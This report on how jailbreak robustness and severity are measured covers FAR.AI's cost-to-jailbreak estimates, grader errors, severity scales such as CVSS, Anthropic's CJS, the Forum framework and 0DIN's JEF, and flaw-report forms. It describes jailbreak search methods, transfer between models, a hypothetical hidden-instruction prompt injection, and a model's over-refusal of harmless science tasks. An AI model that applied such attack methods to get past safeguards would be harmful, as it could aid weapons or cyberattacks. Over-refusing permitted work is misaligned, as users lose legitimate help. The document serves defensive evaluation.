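Timm and colleagues made a second estimate, for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and stops after finding it. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops the weak ones, and tests the rest on about a hundred requests to confirm they are reliable. After correcting for near-duplicates, the estimated cost is between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where the random search found nothing. If the attacker skips the eight-request test, the cost for Grok rises to between $719 and $954.

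The researchers' choice of settings changed the ranking of the domains but not the ranking of the models. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average ($24) but its most expensive by the second method ($206). A standard that requires a cost in dollars would therefore have to specify the attacker's procedure in detail. Otherwise, the figure is useful for little beyond ranking models tested in the same way.

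### Errors by the automated grader

A smaller language model graded the several hundred thousand answers, which were too many for people to read. It checked whether each answer complied with the request, was relevant to it, and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. Timm and colleagues compared the model's labels with human labels on 600 answers, and they matched in 89% of cases. The model wrongly reported a jailbreak in 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real ones.

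The 89% agreement is slightly inflated because the researchers rechecked only the 84 answers on which the grader and the first human label disagreed. Rechecking those could only raise the agreement, which was 86% before.

Missed jailbreaks are a bigger problem because the threshold for a universal jailbreak is so high. In biology, the grader missed a third of real successes. If it missed them evenly across requests, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% and would not count as universal. The misses can't be quite that even, since the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than finding no cyber jailbreaks would be, because the grader missed only 11% of successes in that domain. The errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the models.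 If Claude Fable 5 were as weak as Grok, a grader that missed a quarter of the successes would still have found many of them.

The people who labelled the answers were experienced in attacking models but were not chemists or biologists. They judged whether an answer was specific enough to be useful and did not check that it was correct. The study therefore measures how often safeguards fail, but not how much an attacker would gain.

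### When refusal looks like robustness

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score in FAR.AI's test, and Claude Fable 5 came close to refusing every request in the dangerous domains. When FAR.AI sent its 360 requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's service blocked all of them before the model began to answer. This is a real obstacle for attackers, but Fable 5's classifiers also block harmless requests, and FAR.AI did not measure how many.

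Other testers ran into the problem by accident. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long pieces of work, and flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

GPT-5.6 Sol did well in FAR.AI's test without this much blocking. OpenAI's service stopped only 2.8% of the technical chemistry requests before the model answered, and none of the openly harmful ones. The model itself then refused nearly everything, giving a harmful answer to only one of the 360 requests over ten tries at each. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them when the researchers repeated the question without a jailbreak.

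Testing harmless requests alongside harmful ones shows whether a model also refuses legitimate work. Anthropic does this for its coding assistant, using 61 malicious requests and 61 that are legitimate but sound suspicious. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests and helped with 91.6% of the legitimate ones. Opus 5 refused slightly fewer malicious requests, 89.0%, but helped with 99.8% of the legitimate ones. A developer doing security work would probably prefer Opus 5, even though Sonnet 5 does better on refusals alone.

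### What a failed search proves

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attempts against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Statisticians interpret results like this with the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no success, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. The rule follows from the formula for repeated attempts, which gives about a 5% chance of n failures in a row when the success rate is 3/n.

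For 1,000 trials the limit is 0.3%. FAR.AI drew its sample from more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so the same collection could still contain hundreds of thousands of working universal jailbreaks. But the result shows that an attacker picking combinations at random would probably have to try several hundred to find one. FAR.AI used this to arrive at its lower limit of $14,200.

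The limit applies only to an attacker who searches in this way. The 500 expert combinations were not a random sample, so the rule gives no limit for them, but their failure is informative because the same combinations worked so well against Grok and Gemini. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adjust an attack step by step according to the model's responses. These take more resources but can work particularly well against the best-defended models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that someone has since found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that got it to help with cyberattacks. This does not contradict FAR.AI's result, which did not show that GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreak.

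Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, discusses a similar case. People made 6,000 attempts to trick an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 into revealing a secret, and all failed. By the rule of three, the success rate for such attempts is probably below 0.05%. If it were 0.05%, an attacker who sent another 10,000 emails would almost certainly succeed at least once. Willison found the result encouraging but advised against using such an assistant where one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

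### Counting expert hours

Money is a poor measure of attacks that depend on skill, because the queries may cost almost nothing while the attacker's time is scarce. The UK's AI Security Institute therefore records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

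Seven hours is less than a working day, but the roughly fortyfold increase shows that safeguards can make an attacker's work much harder without making a model secure. Measuring expert time accounts for the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out, but the results are hard to reproduce because another team might be faster or slower, and the same team gets better with practice. A single comparison of two models can't separate these effects from the strength of the safeguards. If the experts give up, the hours they spent are only a lower limit, like FAR.AI's $14,200. A standard would need to require a record of who the testers were, what access and tools they had, and when they stopped.

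### The Minimal Standard as a floor

FAR.AI turned its test into a proposed requirement, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. A model meets the standard if its safeguards prevent anyone from using the listed building blocks, alone or in combination, to reliably get practical help with the weapons and cyberattacks in the study. Timm and colleagues chose this level because other developers already reach it with publicly described defences, such as filters on requests and answers and monitors that read a model's reasoning.

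The standard is presented as a minimum. A model that fails has weaknesses its developer could have fixed with known methods, but a model that passes may still be insecure. A failure is therefore much more informative than a pass. A buyer could reasonably use the standard to rule out Grok 4.5 for a sensitive purpose, but could not conclude from it that Claude Fable 5 is safe.

A developer could train its model to resist only the 67 building blocks. FAR.AI removed details from the public report but gave developers the full version so they could improve their safeguards. Memorising individual prompts would not help much, because there are so many possible combinations, but a classifier could learn to recognise the blocks. This is partly what a minimum standard is meant to achieve, since it is better for a model to resist widely known attacks, but the score would then be a poor guide to how the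 model handles new ones. FAR.AI says it held some attacks back, and it plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change.

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful over time. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases, so the test no longer distinguished between them. The source of the attacks can also distort a comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models that competitors attacked while Gray Swan was collecting its newer set, so Anthropic warns that Gemini's score is not directly comparable with the others.

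Results also apply only to the model version tested. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten biological jailbreaks that the expert's combinations had exposed in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. A certificate for Grok 4.3 would therefore have been misleading about Grok 4.5.

### MLCommons' Resilience Gap

MLCommons, an industry association that runs benchmarks, proposes measuring how much jailbreaks reduce a model's share of safe answers. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) defines the Resilience Gap as the share of safe answers a model gives to hazardous prompts in plain form, minus the share it gives when known jailbreaks are applied to those prompts. If a model answers 95% of the plain prompts safely and 70% of the jailbroken ones, its gap is 25 percentage points.

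The gap separates two problems that a single success rate combines: answering undisguised harmful requests and giving way under attack. But the gap alone can mislead. A model that answers safely only 50% of the time without an attack and 45% under attack has a gap of just five points, although it is far more dangerous than the model with a gap of 25. Goel and colleagues prevent this mistake by reporting the gap with the safety grades for both conditions.

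MLCommons set the original grader's thresholds so that it would rarely accept a harmful answer as safe, even though this meant more false alarms. FAR.AI's grader errs in the opposite direction. Neither approach is wrong, but the two organisations could report different success rates for the same answers. A standard would have to specify which grader to use, or at least require reports to include the grader's error rates.

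The 2025 version was a draft that covered only open-weight models, which it did not name, and took its prompts from a practice set that developers can use while building their models. MLCommons keeps a separate hidden set for its official safety benchmark, partly to stop developers from fitting their models to the test. The draft also averages over many attacks, so it does not show how much work an attacker would need to find the most effective one.

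### Transfer between models

To measure transfer, a tester takes an attack that works on one model and runs it unchanged on others. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of the attacks in an earlier Gray Swan competition also worked on other models. This wide range suggests that testers should report results for each pair of models rather than a single average.

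NIST, the US standards agency, analysed a red-teaming competition with Gray Swan and found that attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the reverse. A jailbreak that works on GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore a reason to test Grok and Gemini immediately, while one that works on Grok may be of little concern to OpenAI. FAR.AI's study partly fits this pattern, since hundreds of combinations that broke Grok or Gemini failed against both of the stronger models.

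## How should the severity of a flaw be scored?

A severity score combines exploitability with the harm a flaw makes possible, so that developers can decide which reports to deal with first. AI developers will always have open reports to rank. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The people designing severity scores for jailbreaks have modeled them on CVSS, the common score in software security.

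### How CVSS arrives at a number

Under CVSS version 3.1, an analyst makes eight judgements about a vulnerability. Four concern exploitability: where an attack can come from, whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. Three concern harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data or systems. The eighth, called scope, is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

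Each answer has a fixed numerical value. In the Tidebook bug, the attacker works over the internet (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), does not have to log in (0.85) and needs no help from another person (0.85). The exploitability sub-score is a constant multiplied by these four values:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

This is the highest possible exploitability sub-score, but many remote flaws reach it. If the attacker needed an ordinary account, the value for privileges would be 0.62 and the sub-score would be 2.8.

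The analyst then adds a sub-score for harm. Tidebook's bug reveals names and phone numbers but does not let anyone change or delete them. If the analyst rates the loss of confidentiality as low, the harm sub-score is 1.4 and the total, which CVSS rounds up, is 5.3, or "medium". If the analyst rates it as high, the harm sub-score is 3.6 and the total is 7.5, or "high".

The same arithmetic reproduces both scores for Proofpoint's spam filter. The first score, 9.1, is the sum of 3.9 for exploitability and 5.2 for harm. The revised score, 3.7, is the sum of 2.2 for exploitability and 1.4 for harm, rounded up. The analysts lowered both components, but the lower harm score accounts for more than two thirds of the drop.

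### Why most jailbreaks would get the same value

People attack a public chatbot over the internet and need at most an ordinary account. The attacker is the user, so nobody else has to help. Nearly every jailbreak would therefore have an exploitability sub-score of 3.9, or 2.8 if the analyst counts the account as a privilege. An analyst might treat an unreliable jailbreak as depending on conditions outside the attacker's control, which would lower the score from 3.9 to 2.2.

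CVSS has no input for the effort of finding an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute found one jailbreak in ten minutes and another in seven hours, and both could score 3.9. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a jailbreak found for $58, and other models on which the same search found none. That jailbreak could also score 3.9, and so could one eventually found for the other models.

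The harm inputs cause a bigger problem. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon has not leaked its owner's data, corrupted it or stopped working. An analyst applying the definitions strictly would rate all three harms "none", and CVSS then sets the score to 0, however easy the attack is. Another analyst might count the forbidden answer as a slight loss of integrity, which would give 5.3 whether the chatbot provided weapon instructions or a rude poem. When Spring and colleagues scored gradient descent, they counted harm to everything a model might control and got 10.0. All three approaches are defensible, but none would help a developer rank a hundred jailbreaks.

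CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, replaced the scoring formula with a lookup table based on experts' rankings. Analysts now rate harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. They also distinguish attacks that need only a routine action from the user from those that need a more deliberate step, such as dismissing a warning. This distinction suits prompt injection attacks such as EchoLeak, in which an employee only has to ask Copilot an ordinary question. Analysts can also record whether an attack could injure people or run automatically, but these supplemental entries do not change the score.

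These changes do little for chatbot jailbreaks, because the attacker still works over the internet without help and the harm is still to people rather than systems. FIRST's specification for version 4.0 of the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* describes the base metrics as "constant over time and across user environments", but the new scales for jailbreaks do not follow this principle.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

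In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which applies only to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

Scorers first rate capability gain by comparing what the jailbroken model produces with what attackers can already get from vulnerability scanners, public attack tools and other models. The top score, 4, is for output that is at the level of a domain expert or greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score because an attacker still needs expertise to pick out the few correct answers. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

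If there is a gain, scorers rate three more axes:

- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability gets 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little work it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. It concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak could be very useful to expert hackers but need a patient prompt writer, which would give it a high gain and a low ease.
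- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The sum of the four scores determines the provisional level, which scorers can raise but not lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include an especially dangerous single output, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, and a jailbreak that the developer cannot block soon. Scorers can also raise the level if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed ones.

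Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials as CJS-0.

The discoverability rule scores privately reported flaws too low. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its release, but their technique could score 0 because they reported it privately. Other people may find the same technique while the reporter stays silent, as several did with ChatGPT in 2023. The time the finder needed would be a better guide to how soon someone else might succeed.

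### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. This framework also covers only cyberattacks. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

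Scorers rate four factors from 0 to 3. The table describes the two ends of each.

| Factor | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable in cyberattacks as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
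| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending on queries, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope make up the severity category, and the two kinds of ease make up likelihood. Scorers add the categories to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how far the other factors can raise or lower the rating, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools cannot be rated high just because it is well known and easy to use.

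The Forum says a 0 means that the developer should deal with a jailbreak through ordinary means, such as its usage policies and standard security ratings, and stresses that the jailbreak may still be harmful. Anthropic's label "informational" could more easily lead a busy team to close the report.

The definitions of the lowest and highest scores for capability gain could conflict. Suppose a jailbreak removes every safeguard from a small, outdated model. The model is then as capable as it would be without safeguards, which suggests a 3, but it can do only what other tools already can, which suggests a 0. The Forum presumably intends a 0, since it treats improvement on existing tools as the main test, but two scorers could read the definitions differently.

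Tom's Hardware calls the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. Quartz (2026) names Google and Microsoft among the companies working with Anthropic on its scale, so three of the Forum's four founders had a part in both the framework and the scale.

### 0DIN's formula

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in AI models, takes a different approach. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* calculates a score from 0 to 10 from test results:

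JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak works on, and BM is the share of tested models it works on. RT, or retargetability, is the share of tested topics the jailbreak works on, and is 0 if nobody can adapt it to a new topic. FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the answers, including how detailed and correct they are.

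0DIN gives the example of a jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average quality of 80%. Its score is 6.95. The earlier version of the scoring system described in 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* had a maximum of ten models, and the maximum is now 31. If the same jailbreak worked on seven of 31 models, its score would be 6.24. Scores from different dates are therefore comparable only if each comes with the list of models.

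JEF's inputs are mostly counts and test results, which another laboratory could check, but none of them measures harm. 0DIN's five standard tests cover illegal drugs, chemical and biological weapons, and the text of a copyrighted novel. Getting a model to recite the novel perfectly raises a jailbreak's score as much as getting perfect instructions for a weapon. JEF also leaves out how much skill the attacker needs and whether the technique is public.

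### One jailbreak on three scales

Suppose someone posts a jailbreak called Lullaby on a public forum, and anyone can paste it into a chatbot. It works on four of 0DIN's five vendors, 20 of the 31 models and four of the five subjects, with an average quality of 80%. It also gets models to write simple malware and find well-known vulnerabilities, but free tools already do both equally well.

Lullaby's JEF score is 10 × (0.20 + 0.097 + 0.24 + 0.24), or 7.8. Its capability gain is zero, so it is CJS-0 under Anthropic's scale, and scorers don't assess the other axes. Under the Forum's framework, it would get a 3 for scope, deployment and discovery, but its capability gain of 0 keeps the final rating at the lowest level.

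Now suppose that one of the 20 models is new and far better at hacking than anything else on sale, and that Lullaby unlocks all of its abilities. The prompt and its JEF score stay the same, but Lullaby now has the highest score on every axis of the other two scales, which makes it CJS-4 and "critical".

In a third version, Lullaby works only on the new model and only for hacking. It still gets the top rating on the hacking scales. Its JEF score falls to 0.5 because it affects only one of five vendors and one of 31 models, and none of JEF's standard tests covers hacking.

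| Version of Lullaby | JEF | Anthropic's scale | Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on 20 models, no better than existing tools | 7.8 | CJS-0 | Lowest |
| Also unlocks one model's unmatched hacking abilities | 7.8 | CJS-4 | Critical |
| Works only on that model, only for hacking | 0.5 | CJS-4 | Critical |

The scales disagree because their designers had different uses in mind. 0DIN has to compare submissions to a bounty programme, where a technique that defeats four companies' safeguards is a valuable discovery even if the answers it has produced so far are harmless. Anthropic and the Forum want to know how much more dangerous an attacker becomes. A standard could use both kinds of measurement, but it would be a mistake to average them. JEF's counts of vendors and models would show whom to warn, and capability gain would show how urgently.

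### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the widely used logging component Log4j, to explain capability gain. According to the security company Rapid7, Log4Shell has a CVSS score of 10, and a fix came out on 10 December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the gain would have been large and the rating severe. If the same jailbreak gets a model to do the same thing today, the gain is zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

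Log4Shell is still dangerous. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied* gives Log4Shell's EPSS score on 11 February 2024, more than two years after the fix, as 0.976. This means an estimated 98% chance of exploitation within thirty days, higher than for 99.998% of scored vulnerabilities. If Harrow still had the old version of Log4j on a server, it should replace that version at once, but it could safely disregard the jailbreak. CVSS and EPSS rate the vulnerability in the server, whereas Anthropic's scale rates how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's chances of finding that vulnerability.

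A baseline can also move within months. In September 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could fully automate exploits about as well as Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes the tests Anthropic then ran itself. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits for the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos. On a harder test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%.

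In June, a jailbreak that gave the public Mythos's full hacking abilities would have had the maximum capability gain. By October, its gain would have been much smaller, although Anthropic had done nothing to the flaw. This is reasonable, since attackers had a new alternative, but it depends on what "available" means. Running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed requires an enormous amount of computing power, which a foreign intelligence service could afford but a teenager could not. Two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 0% on the harder test. A rating is therefore hard to interpret without its date, the tools in the comparison and the kind of attacker the scorer assumed.

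### When weak models excuse one another

A relative measure creates a further problem when several developers' models share a weakness. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models, and Lullaby works on all of them. Each company can point out that an attacker who loses access to its model would use one of the other four. The capability gain from each company's flaw is then zero, so no company has an urgent reason to act, even though attackers would lose a great deal if all five blocked Lullaby.

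The companies are right that a single company's fix would achieve little, but their reasoning lets the developer with the weakest safeguards set the baseline for the rest. The Forum's approach seems vulnerable to this problem. Tom's Hardware's example of zero gain is help with flooding a website with traffic, because attackers can already buy that help on the black market or get it from models with fewer safeguards.

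Anthropic's comparison for the Amazon report included two of its own earlier models, Opus 4.8 and the much smaller Haiku 4.5. That was fair evidence of what attackers could already do. As a general rule, however, counting a developer's own models would let a company lower the rating of a flaw in its new model by continuing to sell an older one with the same abilities.

For a transferable flaw such as Lullaby, scorers could treat all the affected models as one product and compare them only with tools that the flaw does not unlock. The gain would then be what attackers would lose if everyone fixed the flaw. 0DIN has a simpler safeguard against weakly guarded models distorting its results. It accepts a jailbreak only if it works on at least one model from a company other than xAI, Mistral or Cohere, whose models 0DIN considers too willing to break content policies.

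### Scoring Amazon's report on each side's facts

Based on Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 bypass would score CJS-0. If at least eight other models could reproduce the exploit demonstration, the capability gain was zero and scoring would have stopped there.

Fox Business reported the opposite, that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. That closely matches the Forum's definition of a 3 for capability gain and would probably be a 4 on Anthropic's scale. Breadth would also be high. Discoverability could be 0, because Amazon had reported the technique privately. No one has published enough to rate the ease of weaponisation. The total would be well above zero, and officials could have argued for raising it further if they thought Anthropic had no quick fix.

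The two accounts therefore give very different ratings, and nearly all of the difference comes from one input. JEF would not have helped settle the dispute, because a technique that worked on one model and one subject could not have scored above about 3.5 on either account.

The stop rule can also keep scorers from answering Sacks's question about what else the technique might unlock, which is a question of breadth. Scorers who judged the gain from Amazon's easy examples would score that gain as zero and stop before they examined breadth. Anthropic's draft allows scorers to raise a rating when the rubric underestimates the real risk, but it does not require them to try harder tasks first.

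Anthropic's own list of what Fable 5 should block complicates its position. The list has four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find is low-risk, which fits Anthropic's description of the bypass. Developing exploits is high-risk, and Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation. But in one case Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to write exploit code, so the safeguard failed to stop something it was meant to stop, even though the failure gave attackers nothing new. A report form should record both facts, because a developer may need to repair a safeguard even if its failure has so far been harmless.

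### What adding the ranks assumes

The scores on Anthropic's and the Forum's scales are ranks. A 2 is worse than a 1, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, or that one step in breadth matters as much as one step in capability gain. Adding the ranks treats all these steps as equal.

There is one interpretation under which the addition makes sense. Suppose the risk from a jailbreak is the product of its gain G, breadth B, ease of weaponisation W and discoverability D. Logarithms turn a product into a sum:

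log(G × B × W × D) = log G + log B + log W + log D

If each step on every axis multiplied the risk by the same amount, the sum of the ranks would track the logarithm of the risk. This fits Anthropic's description of its levels as exponential. Multiplication also explains the stop rule, because the product is zero if the gain is zero. But developers would need data on real misuse to check the assumption that every step multiplies the risk equally.

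The stop rule also makes the scale very sensitive near zero. In its first version, Lullaby was rated CJS-0 because it added nothing to existing tools. If a scorer instead rated the gain as 1 because Lullaby saved attackers a little time, its full marks for breadth, ease and discoverability would count, and the rating could rise by several levels.

Simple addition can even rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. On the Forum's factors, a public jailbreak with a small capability gain could score 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10. One that unlocks a model's full abilities against a single target, but needs an expert and a large budget, would score 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3. If that target is a power grid, the second jailbreak is clearly more urgent. The Forum's floor and ceiling should correct such cases, and Anthropic's scorers could raise the rating at their discretion. Both corrections make capability gain the deciding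 factor, so they also make an error in scoring it more serious.

### Flaws outside the cyber scales

FAR.AI tested jailbreaks in five domains, including biological and chemical weapons, but Anthropic's and the Forum's scales could rate only the cyberattack jailbreaks. Capability gain is easier to measure in cybersecurity than in biology because testers can give several models the same program and see which ones break it. In biology, they cannot safely find out which model's advice produces the most dangerous pathogen, so they would have to rely on experts' judgement or on harmless substitute tasks. A biological scale could keep the same four axes, but its scores would be less certain and errors could be more serious.

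Prompt injection fits the two scales poorly for another reason. In EchoLeak, the attacker needed Copilot's access to a company's email, not any knowledge of hacking from Copilot. Kumari's *Explained* cites Microsoft's view that an incident's severity depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than on the jailbreak technique alone. By that measure, an injection that makes Tidebook's assistant recommend the raspberry jam is trivial, while the same injection in an assistant that can issue refunds could empty Harrow's account. CVSS suits EchoLeak better than either jailbreak scale because the harm was a loss of confidentiality.

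None of the three jailbreak scales has a separate input for whether attackers are already using the technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in cyberattacks, so the omission matters in practice. Software teams can check the KEV catalogue for known exploitation, but a jailbreak scorer would have to treat such exploitation as a discretionary reason to raise the rating.

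### Would independent scorers agree?

A company that rates flaws in its own models has an interest in low scores. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities, which it notes some do. Anthropic's rule against lowering a provisional rating offers limited protection, because a developer can still score capability gain low at the start.

Even scorers without a stake can disagree. In an older comparison by NVD, its analysts and the organisation that submitted CVE-2021-45721 differed on four of CVSS's eight inputs. The submitter thought the attacker needed high privileges and could seriously harm confidentiality and integrity. NVD's analysts thought the attacker needed no privileges and could do only slight harm to either, but that the damage crossed a security boundary.

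Both sets of answers score 6.1 under the version 3.1 formula. Someone who compared only the totals would conclude that the two raters agreed, although one described a serious flaw that few people could exploit and the other a minor flaw that almost anyone could. One vulnerability doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to publish the individual inputs with every score and to measure agreement on each input separately.

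Anthropic's public ledger of vulnerability reports for ordinary software has more than 7,000 entries. Once Anthropic has sent a report to the software's maintainer, the entry can show Claude's severity rating next to an outside firm's. Developers could likewise publish their own severity ratings for jailbreaks next to an independent tester's. The Forum plans to try version 1.0 on different jailbreaks. If it had several teams score each one independently, it would learn which definitions people interpret differently. The most useful test cases would be ones like Amazon's, where the capability gain is in dispute.

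### A decision tree and a score for agents

Some software teams have stopped using a severity score to set deadlines. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for US federal agencies with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree. Resilient Cyber also cites research that found choosing which vulnerabilities to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

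SSVC leads to a decision instead of a number. In the version CISA published for general use, an analyst considers whether attackers are exploiting the vulnerability, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation's work and to public welfare. Each combination of answers leads to one of four decisions, so the analyst doesn't have to add a rank for automation to a rank for public welfare. The decisions range from monitoring the vulnerability to fixing it as soon as possible.

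Different organisations can also reach different decisions about the same flaw. Suppose Lullaby works on the model that Harrow rents. The model's developer has millions of users, some of them criminals, and might need to block the technique that day. Harrow's assistant can only look up bookings, so Harrow could wait for the developer's repair. If the assistant could also issue refunds, Harrow might switch off refunds while it waited. With a single CJS level, both companies would get the same answer.

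Someone using a decision tree still has to decide in advance which combination of answers justifies taking a model offline, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about that. SSVC also depends on information about exploitation and affected systems, which Resilient Cyber points out is still incomplete even for ordinary software. For jailbreaks, most of that information is in the developers' private logs.

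The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from the software-security organisation OWASP, is an attempt to score the whole system around a model. It had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026. AIVSS produces a number, as CVSS does, but covers data poisoning, model manipulation and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks. Its first priority is AI agents, which can act through tools. It also connects to SSVC's decision trees, so an organisation can use the score as one input to a decision.

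AIVSS would therefore suit Tidebook's assistant better than the jailbreak scales, because the danger there depends on which tools Harrow connects. It is less suited to the question that divided Anthropic and the government, because the feared harm came from Fable 5's knowledge of hacking, which an attacker could have used anywhere. Resilient Cyber considers OWASP the most suitable host for a common jailbreak scale, partly because its members include government agencies and banks as well as AI developers. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of AIVSS and acknowledges the bias.

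## What should a flaw report contain, and where should it go?

An analyst can't reproduce or score a flaw without details that only the finder has at first. If the treasurer tells Harrow only that its assistant said something odd yesterday, nobody there can tell which model answered her, whether it would say the same thing again, or whether other companies' assistants have the same problem. Many finders also have nowhere to send a report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no disclosure channel and that only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

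### What the recipient needs to know

Suppose the village fête's organisers also put their hidden sentence about the raspberry jam in the event description on Tidebook's calendar, and the assistant recommends the jam to some people who ask what is on that weekend. The treasurer notices and pastes the description into three chat assistants from other developers. Two of them also recommend the jam, so she has found a transferable flaw. The table shows what a useful report would contain.

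| Detail | The treasurer's answer | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Product, model and version | Tidebook's assistant, model unknown; chat assistants A, B and C, with versions | Staff might otherwise test a version without the flaw |
| Access route | Harrow's website; the developers' own apps for A, B and C | Each route may have different filters |
| Settings | Defaults, with extended reasoning off | A different mode may give a different answer |
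| Time and place | 5 September, 10:20 to 11:40, United Kingdom | The developer can find the conversations in its logs and check which laws apply |
| Steps and evidence | The event description, her exact question and every reply | Staff can repeat the test |
| Frequency | Tidebook 12 of 40 tries, A 6 of 40, B 2 of 40, C 0 of 40 | Staff know how many tries they need |
| People affected | Anyone who asks about events | This helps with ranking |
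| Publication | None so far, none planned before a repair | A public flaw is more urgent |

An analyst can use the reported frequency to decide how many times to try to reproduce the flaw. If a flaw appears in a share p of independent tries, the analyst needs about ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is nine tries for Tidebook's 30% and 59 for assistant B's 5%. An analyst who tried B ten times and saw no jam would have no good reason to close the report.

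Forty tries in a row failed on assistant C, but by the rule of three the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, which is higher than the rate the treasurer measured for B. She should therefore tell C's developer too, and give the number of tries instead of calling C unaffected.

### The form proposed in 2025

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by 34 authors from software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy, proposed a standard form for flaw reports. Two of them describe the form in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025). A reporter lists the system, timestamps, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the recipient prioritize it. For flaws in a model's output, they recommend including statistics on how often the bad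 output appears for relevant prompts.

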